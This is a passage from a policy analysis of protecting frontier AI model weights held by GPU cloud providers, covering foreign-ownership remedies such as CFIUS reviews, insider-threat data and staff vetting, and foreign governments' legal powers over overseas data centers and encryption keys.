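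RAND compares SL5 to Top Secret/SCI protection, which makes this test relevant to model weights. If a lab accepts the comparison, an arrangement like a special security agreement should not be enough by itself at SL5. The lab would also need either a proxy-style arrangement or a separate decision that the provider is worth the remaining risk. The lab is poorly placed to make that decision alone, because it wants the chips and would not suffer all the harm from a theft.

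### What CFIUS can impose

CFIUS, which the Treasury chairs, can review a foreign investment in a GPU cloud even if the company does no government work. The committee can clear the investment, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it.

A 2018 law extended CFIUS's authority beyond takeovers to some smaller investments in US businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This power applies only if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a role in important decisions. Even a 3% stake might be covered if it came with an observer seat, though a passive stake of that size usually would not be. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns data center developers that minority stakes may trigger a review and advises them to allow time for it. PYMNTS's *National Security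 Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that advanced computing makes scrutiny more likely.

The government and the companies usually put the conditions in an agreement. It might deny the investor access to technical data, limit who can enter a site, or require a government-approved security officer or an outside monitor. CFIUS generally keeps these agreements confidential, so a lab may know that its provider passed a review without knowing what the provider promised. The lab should ask for the relevant terms, or at least written confirmation that they don't conflict with the lab's own requirements.

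CFIUS review also has a large gap because it mainly covers investments in existing US businesses. A foreign company that builds a new US data center itself may avoid review unless the land is near a listed military installation or in another covered location. CFIUS could examine a small foreign investment in Crusoe but never review a large new site that Nebius builds.

### How well these safeguards have worked

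The public record gives some reason to doubt the government's oversight. *Defense Industrial Security*, a 1996 report by the congressional watchdog GAO, reviewed voting trusts, proxy agreements and special security agreements and identified weaknesses in the protection they gave. In 2005 GAO concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient, partly because it relied on contractors to report foreign business dealings and some had not done so when the dealings occurred. These findings are old, and the government has since changed both the rules and the agency that enforces them. But a GPU cloud's customer would still have to rely on the company's own reporting, because the company knows about a new loan or shareholder before anyone else does.

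In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile US, whose controlling shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, for breaking an agreement connected with its takeover of Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and had not reported some incidents promptly. CFIUS did not accuse Deutsche Telekom of taking the data. The case shows that a large company with an owner from an allied country can still break its security commitments. The penalty may also come years later, when it would do little for a lab whose weights had already been copied.

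### Nebius after the break with Yandex

Nebius's parent company was once Yandex N.V., the Dutch holding company of Russia's largest search engine. In February 2024 it agreed to sell its Russian businesses for 475 billion rubles, then just over $5 billion, to a group that included Yandex managers and Russian investors. The price reflected a discount of at least 50% that Russia required from companies based in countries it considered unfriendly. According to the company's announcement, the businesses for sale brought in more than 95% of its revenue. The sale closed that July.

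The Dutch company kept a data center in Finland, three smaller technology businesses and the cloud business that became Nebius. About 1,300 employees stayed with it. Arkady Volozh, a cofounder of Yandex, took over as chief executive. He had resigned from Yandex in 2022 after the EU sanctioned him, and in 2023 he publicly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024.

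Before the sale, Russia had a way to influence Yandex N.V. that a list of large shareholders would not have shown. Under a 2019 restructuring, a foundation set up to protect Russian national interests held a single special share in the company, which let it nominate two directors and block certain transactions, including some transfers of important technology. The sale removed the reason for these powers. A lab checking Nebius should confirm that its current articles of association grant no similar powers, and should also look at the founder's shares, which carry ten votes each.

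The sale was a much stronger remedy than a security agreement. The Russian buyers took the Russian business and did not gain control of Nebius, so Moscow appears to have lost its main way to influence the company through ownership. The remaining links are mostly personal. Some Nebius staff used to work for Yandex, and some may still have family, friends or property in Russia. Rejecting Nebius because of its former owner would not address this staffing risk at other companies that hire former Yandex engineers.

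### G42's stake in Cerebras

Cerebras is a California company that makes AI chips and sells computing on them. In its September 2024 prospectus, it disclosed that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. G42 owned less than 5% of Cerebras but had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and US officials had worried about G42's past links with China.

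Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the planned purchase. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only nonvoting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed the committee no longer had jurisdiction. The review nevertheless continued, leaving Cerebras's plans to go public uncertain. In March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

Giving up the votes dealt with only one source of power, probably the smaller one. A customer that provides 87% of a company's revenue can threaten to leave, and managers have to take that threat seriously even if the customer owns no shares. The FOCI remedies address this by allowing the government to require a company to reduce its foreign income. The CFIUS clearance is some evidence that US officials found the risk acceptable, but it doesn't establish that Cerebras could protect a frontier model, because CFIUS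 was judging an investment and neither company has published a full account of any conditions.

### Megaspeed and the problem of hidden owners

All these remedies depend on knowing who the owner is. That can be difficult, as it is with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. The same two Singapore citizens are the only officers listed at both. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, although its filings showed only $10 million in financing in 2023. Thairath Online, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and did not explain how it paid for its chips. Supplier credit or advance payments from customers might account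 for the difference, but either way, someone not identified in the register was probably providing a great deal of money.

The register also did not reliably show who ran the company. AsiaOne cites media reports that Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023. But a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) describes US agents interviewing Huang as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed has said that Huang left in August 2025.

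Reporters and politicians have traced Megaspeed's origins to China. Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter calling the company a spin-off of 7Road, which the letter described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the same investors and partnerships recurring behind a series of related Chinese companies. Past investment does not prove present control, but a lab would want an explanation before giving such a company access to anything valuable.

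On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. The department did not claim to have proved any diversion, and it did not cite hidden ownership. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing is evidence that officials distrusted Megaspeed's handling of chips, but it is not an official finding about who controls the company.

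The blacklist doesn't identify every listed company's owner. News reports say Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the listed companies, is an Alibaba subsidiary, but the rule doesn't list a parent company. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The delay before the blacklisting is also a problem for anyone who relies on official lists. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the blacklisting came 17 months after that.

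A 2025 Commerce Department rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) discusses, extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones and made exporters responsible for resolving doubts about ownership. The bureau then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, or later if it extends the suspension. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* lists a 2026 document that appears to extend it. Even in force, the rule would not cover a company whose only listed owner held a 30% stake and a veto.

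American companies can have hidden foreign investors too. ProPublica reported testimony that SpaceX preferred Chinese investors to buy in through offshore vehicles in places such as the Cayman Islands. Of the 13 lawyers and other experts ProPublica consulted, 12 could think of no reason for this other than hiding Chinese ownership. The testimony included no allegation that the investments were illegal or that the Chinese government directed them. Still, a lab that investigated the owners of only foreign providers could miss a hidden investor in an American one.

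To verify ownership, a lab has to trace each significant holding through every fund and shell company to people, a government or a widely held public company. It also needs the shareholder agreements, special share rights, major loans and equipment leases. It should then check the provider's account of its funding against its finances. A company whose assets grow ninetyfold in a year should be able to show who paid. The lab cannot rely on a government register for this, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. If a provider cannot or will not identify a large owner, the lab cannot choose a suitable remedy and should keep its weights elsewhere.

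### A 30% owner with one board seat

Suppose a frontier lab wants a dedicated cluster from Larkfield Compute, an invented US company. A Dutch industrial group owns 30% and appoints one of Larkfield's seven directors. An American founder owns 45%, and small investors hold the rest. The lab has traced the Dutch group's ownership to a widely held public company and found no special shares or unusual loans.

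The government remedy that fits best is a security control agreement. DCSA's example is a Danish company with a 25% stake and the right to a board seat. The Dutch group has considerable influence, but it controls only one director and the founder can outvote it. A board resolution would be too weak because the group has a seat, while a proxy agreement would take away more power than the group appears to have.

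Under the lab's contract, Larkfield would appoint an independent American director and create a security committee that excluded the Dutch group's representative. The representative could still see revenue, borrowing and general business plans, but only the committee would receive building layouts, staff lists, audit findings and anything about the lab's systems. The committee would also approve visits by the Dutch group's employees and any decision to replace the head of security. Larkfield would have to report new loans and changes in ownership before they took effect, and the lab could remove its weights if it objected.

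The answer changes if the founder sells to hundreds of small investors. If the holders of only 55% of the shares then voted, the Dutch group would cast about 55% of the votes and might be able to choose most of the board. Larkfield would need something closer to a special security agreement. The exemption for allies would not cover a Dutch parent, so by the government's standards the most sensitive work would require the extra test or a proxy agreement.

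None of these agreements would stop a Larkfield technician from taking a bribe, and under RAND's SL4 ban on third-party access, the lab would still have to keep Larkfield's staff away from the weights. But such an agreement can prevent the Dutch group from quietly changing those arrangements later.

If a company controlled by the Chinese government held the same 30%, the lab would have good reason to turn Larkfield down. Even under a security control agreement, that company would have a board seat, see the finances and have regular contact with the managers. The lab would be relying on Larkfield to notice every attempt to gain more access.

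## Multinational staff

An agreement that limits an owner does not stop a foreign intelligence service from approaching employees, which it can do without owning any shares. An insider is anyone with authorized access who misuses it, whether willingly, for pay or under threat. One proposed safeguard is to deny foreign nationals access to the weights. How much this would help depends on how well nationality predicts who becomes an insider, and on whether a lab could do better by giving fewer people access.

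### How a state turns an employee

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for a Defense Department research center on personnel security, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about 24%, and family or friends recruited the other 16%. A GPU cloud therefore has to guard against unhappy employees who make the first contact as well as against recruiters.

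A recruiter's first payments can look like ordinary business. Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in Louisiana who secretly worked for a Chinese official, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo paid for restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas, and talked about making Bergersen a partner in a consulting firm. He first asked for open reports, then for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan. Another of Kuo's sources, a retired Air Force officer, wrote "opinion papers" for $800 to $1,500 each. A recruiter might similarly offer an engineer at a GPU cloud money to write about liquid cooling, then ask about one customer's cluster, and eventually ask for a password.

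Money was the most common motive in the post-1990 group, making up 28% of the motives Herbig recorded. Loyalty to another country or cause came next, at 22%. Ben-Ami Kadish, who was born in Connecticut and grew up in British Palestine, let an Israeli handler photograph about 150 documents from the US Army arsenal where he worked, and took no money for it. Such loyalty is a more common motive among people with foreign backgrounds, but 13 of the 30 people in the post-1990 group who had it were born in the United States. Resentment at work, a wish for recognition and a wish to please someone together made up 44% of motives, and people of any nationality can have these.

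Threats against relatives are the method most closely tied to nationality, but they are rare in Herbig's data. Coercion played some part for 11 of the 209 people and was not the main motive of anyone who began after 1979. Herbig partly attributes the decline to the end of communist control in Eastern Europe, where governments could threaten the relatives of people living in the West. A GPU cloud can take only limited reassurance from this, because everyone in the dataset was an American citizen and the data therefore cannot show how often states threaten the relatives of engineers on work visas.

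A state can also prepare someone before they apply for the job. In 1985 Cuban intelligence trained two American graduate students, Marta Rita Velazquez and Ana Montes, and had them practice for polygraph tests. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. A planted applicant is hard to catch with a background check because the applicant and the intelligence service have had years to prepare.

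### Which jobs give an insider a route

Most people at a GPU cloud cannot reach a customer's weights. The table lists the jobs that matter most on a dedicated cluster.

| Job | What a recruited employee could do | On site? | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware technician | Take a drive or attach a device during a repair | Yes | Escorts, searches and encrypted drives |
| Network engineer | Copy traffic between storage and servers | Usually not | Encryption with keys that only the lab holds |
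| Firmware engineer | Hide code in an update to the servers' low-level software | No | Review by a second engineer; hardware that rejects unapproved updates |
| Administrator | Create a login for an outsider or turn off the logs | No | Approval by a second person; logs that the lab keeps |
| Support engineer | Use a real or invented fault to get a temporary login or a crash file | No | Short logins that the lab must approve |

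A firmware engineer could probably do the most damage at once, because one update can reach thousands of machines, while a technician can tamper with only a few in a shift. Four of the five jobs can be done from another country, so a lab that checks only the people who enter the building will miss most of the risk.

Employees without access can still help a foreign service. Someone in sales may know which site holds a particular lab's cluster, and someone in human resources may know which administrator is in debt. In Herbig's post-1990 group, 43% had no security clearance when they began spying.

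### What the records of known spies show

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents a much larger dataset of spying on American soil against the government and private organizations. The dataset also includes people who broke arms-export law, many of whom smuggled weapons to Mexican criminals, so the figures without those cases are more relevant to model weights.

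| Dataset | Period | People | Born in the US | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig, everyone | 1947–2015 | 209 | 159 (76%) | 50 (24%), all naturalized |
| Herbig, began in 1990 or later | 1990–2015 | 67 | 44 (66%) | 23 (34%), all naturalized |
| Nowrasteh, everyone | 1990–2019 | 1,485 | 583 (39%) | 890 (60%) |
| Nowrasteh, without arms-export cases | 1990–2019 | 670 | 296 (44%) | 374 (56%) |

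In both datasets, people born abroad make up a larger share of the spies than of the population. Excluding the arms-export cases, Nowrasteh estimated that the authorities identified about 1 in 5.3 million foreign-born people as spies each year, about five times the rate for people born in the United States (1 in 25.8 million). The rate for people born in China was about 1 in 614,000, or 42 times the US-born rate, and the rate for people born in Iran was higher still. The gap between residents may be wider, because Nowrasteh included short-term visitors in the foreign-born population.

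These figures describe birthplace, while a ban on foreign nationals would depend on citizenship. An engineer born in Tehran who became a US citizen at ten counts as foreign-born in Nowrasteh's data but would pass a citizens-only rule. All 209 people in Herbig's data would also pass it.

Even a rule based on birthplace would miss many spies. Nowrasteh found 175 people who had spied for China, again leaving out the arms-export cases. Of these, 112 were born in China and 42 in the United States. Excluding everyone born in China would have missed 36% of them. The real share could be larger, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home countries unless there was evidence otherwise.

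### What conviction data cannot show

The records cover only spies whom the authorities found. Well-trained agents are less likely to be found than amateurs, and a state would probably use its best people to steal a frontier model.

The authorities also tend to find spies where they look for them. Nowrasteh counted 17 Chinese-born spies between 1990 and 2003 but 167 between 2004 and 2019. China may have spied more in the later period, or investigators may have paid it more attention. Spies for friendly countries may hardly appear in such counts. US officials believed that Israel spied extensively in the mid-1990s, but prosecutors rarely brought cases. This matters for a lab that feels safer because its provider employs many engineers from allied countries.

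Some people in the data may be innocent. Nowrasteh included people who were wanted or awaiting trial, as well as those convicted. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the main US law against economic espionage, found that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may have been innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Kim warned that racial bias might not fully explain the difference.

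The rates also compare whole populations, and most people in them have no access to secrets. Chinese-born engineers are common in American technology companies, so a higher rate of known theft may partly reflect more opportunity to steal. A fair comparison would be between people with the same access at the same company, but no public dataset seems to provide one.

These problems could account for much of a fivefold gap but are less likely to explain all of a 42-fold one. It is reasonable to conclude that strong ties to a state trying to steal the weights raise the risk, and that merely being foreign is a much weaker sign of risk.

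### Fewer people or fewer foreigners

Suppose that 500 people at Larkfield Compute, the invented provider with the Dutch shareholder, can reach a lab's weights. Of these, 200 are foreign nationals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being turned during the contract. The other 300 are citizens, each with a chance of 1 in 3,000. The expected number of insiders is the sum of everyone's chances:

- With the current staff, it is 200/1,000 + 300/3,000 = 0.30.
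- If Larkfield replaces every foreign national with a citizen, it is 500/3,000 = 0.17.
- If Larkfield instead cuts access to 30 people in the same proportions, it is 12/1,000 + 18/3,000 = 0.018.

An expected number of 0.30 insiders means about a 26% chance of having at least one. The ban lowers that chance to about 15%, while the cut lowers it to under 2% and lets Larkfield keep its best engineers, whatever passports they hold. Doing both would lower the expected number to 0.010.

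The result depends on how much riskier the foreign nationals are than the citizens. The next table keeps the citizens' rate at 1 in 3,000 and varies the foreign nationals' rate.

| Risk of a foreign national compared with a citizen | Current staff | All citizens | 30 people, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 3 times | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.018 |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.026 |
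| 40 times | 2.77 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 times | 6.77 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Foreign nationals account for most of the expected insiders once each is more than 1.5 times as risky as a citizen. But the ban works better than the cut only if each is at least about 40 times as risky. That is far above the fivefold difference Nowrasteh found for foreign-born people as a whole, though close to the figure for people born in China.

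A small group can also account for most of the extra risk in an average. Suppose ten of the 200 foreign nationals are 40 times as risky as a citizen, because of close ties to the attacking state, and the other 190 are no riskier than citizens. The expected number of insiders is still about 0.30. Replacing just those ten lowers it to 0.17, the same as banning all 200 would. If Larkfield can identify the ten, the broader ban adds the cost of replacing the other 190 without reducing the risk further.

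The example probably overstates the benefit of the cut, because a state chooses its targets and could spend much more effort on each person if there were only 30. To cancel the benefit, it would have to make each of them about 17 times as likely to turn. The rates may also be too low for the strongest attackers. RAND's figure for a top-priority bribery operation is over 80%, which is at least 1 in 310 per person if spread evenly over 500 people. At that rate, a group of 30 would still have about a 9% chance of containing an insider. A lab that wants to stop such an operation also needs to make sure that one insider is not enough.

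### Grading people by what they can reach

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) would have a lab run a private vetting scheme that assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. US agencies already do something similar, sorting national security positions into three levels by how much damage someone in the job could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*).

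Everyone in the scheme fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the government uses for clearances. At levels 4 and 5, investigators also interview the employee and the employee's references. The obligations become stricter at each level:

- Level 3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- Level 4 staff must also give notice of travel.
- Level 5 staff must also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

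The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. For a GPU cloud, the hard part would be keeping the number of staff at level 5 small. If every administrator and firmware engineer can reach the weights, they all need the most expensive checks, and dividing staff into levels achieves little.

Two people with level 5 vetting must be in the protected area at all times, and level 4 staff, like vendors, need an escort. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a level 5 custodian. A lab can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

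In the Larkfield example, a two-person rule would make a large difference. With 30 people, the chance of having at least one insider is about 1 in 56, while the chance of having two is only about 1 in 6,500 if people turn independently. But one spy can lead to another, as when Velazquez recruited Montes for Cuba and as with the family and friends in Herbig's data. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7*, which covers staff who manage the master key for the internet's address system, warns that careless personnel security would jeopardize controls that rely on several people. Larkfield could reduce this risk by rotating the pairs and not pairing relatives or close friends.

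Escorts also need to understand what they are watching. A guard can stop a technician from pocketing a drive but probably cannot tell a normal firmware update from a malicious one. Microsoft had the same problem when it used American escorts to supervise engineers in China. An escort for a firmware engineer needs to be another firmware engineer with the authority to stop the work.

### Looking for ties instead of passports

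A company could borrow from section 126.18 of ITAR, the US weapons-export rules, to find people like the ten at Larkfield. The State Department wrote the section mainly for foreign companies that lawfully receive US defense technology and employ people from third countries, so it is a good model for a provider such as Nebius. The company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with listed countries or, as Just Security explains, rely on a clearance from its own government instead. The screening covers travel, personal or business ties, and any other behavior that suggests a risk of diversion.

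A GPU cloud could ask everyone with access to the weights, including citizens, the same questions about foreign ties. It could move an employee with such ties to a different cluster or limit what they can do alone, rather than reject them. In serious cases, such as when an engineer's parents live under the likely attacker's control, keeping the engineer away from the weights also protects the parents, because the state has less reason to threaten them.

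Just Security recommends a similar approach for labs. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. People who test unreleased models would have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights would face the most scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. If a GPU cloud's staff had access to unencrypted weights, most of the jobs in the table above would belong in this last group.

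Contact screening, even by the government, can fail because it depends partly on what employees disclose. Benjamin Bishop, an American citizen and retired Army officer with a Top Secret clearance, worked as a contractor at a US military command in Hawaii. He began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he hid it by changing her name on the form to a masculine version.

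### What the government could add

A company can check an applicant's court records, credit history and references, but it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether the applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House issued in June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic, could help companies with such checks. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting personnel and improving data center security.

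The reference to data centers suggests that a GPU cloud could ask to take part, though agencies may be reluctant to share intelligence with a foreign-owned company. The agencies will also know less about staff who recently arrived from countries that don't share records.

The SL5 Task Force now treats government help as one of two ways to vet people who can enter a weight enclave alone. A weight enclave is the isolated network inside one building that holds the protected weights. *Personnel Screening*, in a working copy of the draft standard updated on June 4 (SL5 Task Force, 2026), describes a formal government partnership as the stronger option but says it may need new legal authority. The other option is the private five-level scheme, which a lab could start without the government. The task force calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research, so a provider cannot yet buy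 a finished version of either.

Government vetting is stronger but far from reliable. More than half of the spies in Herbig's post-1990 group held a security clearance when they began spying. Even if the government vetted every employee, a provider would still need the two-person rule and a short access list.

### Where the law limits vetting

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, restricts secret background checks. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organization works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony cited by Just Security that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. If the report explains why investigators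 suspect an applicant, it could alert a foreign intelligence service to what the investigators know.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but an employee might lose a job without learning why, and the company could not assess the evidence. The article also proposes that Congress override such state laws for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Monitoring people after they start work raises further legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric data law among the obstacles they have not resolved.

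Nationality rules can also break anti-discrimination law. Under US immigration law, an employer generally may not turn away permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because they are not citizens. An exception applies if a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, but a lab's private contract with a GPU cloud is none of these. A rule that admits all US persons is easier to defend because it covers permanent residents and people with certain protected status as well as citizens. Temporary visa holders do not have the same protection against citizenship rules.

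The Civil Rights Act separately prohibits discrimination by national origin, which protects an American citizen born in China. It makes an exception for jobs that legally require a government clearance, but looking after unclassified model weights ordinarily doesn't require one. Companies in the European Union generally cannot favor their own country's citizens over those of other member states, so Nebius generally could not reserve the most sensitive jobs in Amsterdam for Dutch engineers.

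Contact screening carries some of the same legal risk, because questions about ties to China will affect Chinese-born employees more than others. A provider can reduce that risk by asking everyone in the same job the same questions, recording how each answer bears on access to the weights, and letting employees explain their ties before it decides.

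## Overseas sites and foreign law

Even if a lab asks its provider's engineers about their foreign ties, they remain subject to the laws of the countries where they work. A government has the most power over buildings, companies and people in its own territory, so the risk from a provider's overseas business depends on what the provider keeps in each country.

### Three kinds of overseas business

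A list of the countries where a provider operates does not show where it stores the weights or where the servers' administrators work. The provider may store the weights abroad, or store them in the lab's home country while engineers abroad administer the servers. It may also keep both the weights and their administrators in the home country and run unrelated sites abroad for other customers.

| What the foreign government might do | Weights on its territory | Only administrators on its territory | Only unrelated sites on its territory |
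|---|---|---|---|
| Order disclosure | The operator hands over any copy it can reach | Engineers hand over whatever their logins can reach | Nothing to hand over, unless local staff can log in to the home site |
| Order secret help | A technician attaches a device or copies traffic | An administrator creates a login or sends a malicious update | Local staff tamper with software that the home site also uses |
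| Enter the building | Agents reach the servers | Agents reach offices and laptops | Agents reach servers with no copy of the weights |
| Seize equipment | It gets drives and running machines | It gets laptops, which may hold passwords | It gets chips and other customers' data |
| Pressure local staff | They have physical access | They have privileged access | They have no access, but may know who does |

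If the weights are stored abroad, the host government can physically access the hardware. A raid is hard to hide, which gives the lab a chance to cut off the site. A government that wanted to keep copying new models would probably prefer a secret order to the operator, because it wouldn't alert the lab.

Overseas sites can also put outsiders close to a lab's servers. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn about colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building. Landlords rarely disclose their other tenants, so a lab's racks could stand next to a Chinese company's, and short-term local contractors often replace parts. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which another tenant stole weights, and a lab can avoid most of this risk by renting a whole building. Labs now have to set their own conditions on where weights are stored and with what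 safeguards, because the January 2025 US rule that covered this is, as Shah and Feldman note, effectively dead.

Administrators abroad are easier to overlook than overseas sites because the servers they manage count as domestic. Microsoft, for example, had engineers in China work on systems in American data centers under the supervision of American escorts. The Chinese government could have ordered an engineer to misuse a session or taken the engineer's laptop, even though it could not have entered the data centers. The customer might have seen only routine maintenance. US prosecutors could charge such an engineer later, but probably could not have the engineer arrested.

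Overseas sites that don't handle the weights give the host government only indirect leverage. It can seize chips, withdraw a license or detain employees until the company cooperates, and this pressure is serious if the country provides much of the company's income. But an executive who gave in would still need someone at home to reach the weights, and that person would have to get past the lab's own controls.

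### What four governments can order

The table compares laws in China, the UK, the US and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

| Law | Who must comply | Secrecy | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | All organizations and citizens, with no stated exemption for foreign companies in China | Anyone who helps must keep what they learn secret | None required |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to cover many cloud companies, including some based abroad | Recipients generally may not reveal an order | A senior judge must normally approve an order before it takes effect |
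| US CLOUD Act (2018) | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, wherever they store the data | A court can impose it | A judge must issue a warrant for the contents of customers' files |
| UAE criminal procedure law (2022) | People and companies in the UAE | Those involved must keep the investigation secret | Prosecutors can authorize searches and seizures without a judge |

China's law is the broadest. Article 7 sets out a general duty to help intelligence agencies, and Article 14 lets the agencies ask for that help directly. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers enter restricted places, examine files, and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone can report abuses to the authorities, but the law gives a company no way to challenge an order in court before obeying it. A lab should assume that the operator of a data center in China, or an administrator living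 there, cannot refuse to help.

The British act also lets the government compel operators to help in secret. An agency with an equipment interference warrant may break into a computer and require an operator to assist. The government can separately order an operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption. In February 2025, after news reports of such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. Apple was not free to confirm receiving the order. Judicial approval makes an arbitrary order less likely, but it doesn't help a lab that objects to an order the judge considers necessary and proportionate.

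The CLOUD Act matters most to labs outside the US. If a French lab rents servers in Frankfurt from an American company, US prosecutors can use a warrant to obtain the files there. They need probable cause that the files are evidence of a crime, so the act would be a poor tool for taking a competitor's model. Because the CLOUD Act deals with criminal evidence, the closer counterpart to China's law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies obtain secret orders for intelligence purposes, with oversight from a special court.

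In the Gulf, written law is a weaker guide to what a government will do. All executive, legislative and judicial authority in the UAE ultimately rests with the hereditary rulers of its seven emirates, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2025). Saudi Arabia's ruler can change a law within weeks if it obstructs the country's strategy. A company in either country would have to rely less on the courts than on the government's wish to keep receiving American chips.

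### Encrypted files and their keys

An order to hand over files reveals little if the files are encrypted and the recipient has no key. Modern encryption commonly uses a 256-bit key, which has about 10^77 possible values. A billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. A government that seizes a powered-off drive therefore needs the key, which the lab can keep in another country.

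When a server abroad starts in such an arrangement, it requests the decryption key from the lab's own system. The lab checks the server before sending the key and can refuse the next request if something looks wrong. The server keeps the key only in memory, so the weights on its drives become unreadable when the power goes off. Soldiers who enter without cutting the power might still get the key and the weights unless confidential computing protects the server.

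Who holds the key also affects who can obey an order to decrypt the weights. The CLOUD Act does not itself require a provider to decrypt anything. Britain can require an operator to remove encryption that the operator applied or that someone applied on its behalf. That power would cover a cloud company's own disk encryption, but probably not encryption that the lab added with its own key. Another British law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets authorities demand a key from a person who has it, so the lab's London office should not hold the key either. Refusing can bring up to five years in prison in national security cases.

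Under China's general duty to assist, officials could tell a provider that doesn't have the encryption key to help them get it, for example by altering the server's low-level software before the next restart. The encryption would then fail without anyone disclosing the key.

A government can also store an encrypted drive for years. If its spies later steal the key from the lab's headquarters, they can read the old copy, which the lab can no longer re-encrypt. Using a different key for each site, and destroying that site's key after a seizure, would prevent this.

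### Why the type of work matters

Brookings recommends deciding which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than accepting or rejecting overseas sites as a whole. Its August 2026 paper, which Google's philanthropic arm funded, sets out questions for nine months of further research and does not yet rate any country. The paper separates theft or sabotage of what a data center holds from three other dangers: the host government may use its legal powers, it may gain leverage because moving the equipment would cost too much, and an enemy may attack the building.

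On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. Destroying a server doesn't give the attacker the weights stored on it, but drives could easily go missing from an evacuated building with broken doors. A lab with weights in such a region needs a way to destroy the encryption keys remotely and account for every drive afterward.

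Training can happen almost anywhere, so a lab can keep it at home, but the weights still leave the country if the lab runs the model abroad. Labs have a commercial reason to do this because inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, works faster near those users. Each site that runs the model needs a complete copy of the weights. Egan recommends keeping the frontier of training in the US and its closest allies, while supplying other partners with less computing power. Limiting a partner's chips could stop it from training a frontier model, but even a small cluster can hold a frontier model's weights.

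### What the Gulf agreements protect

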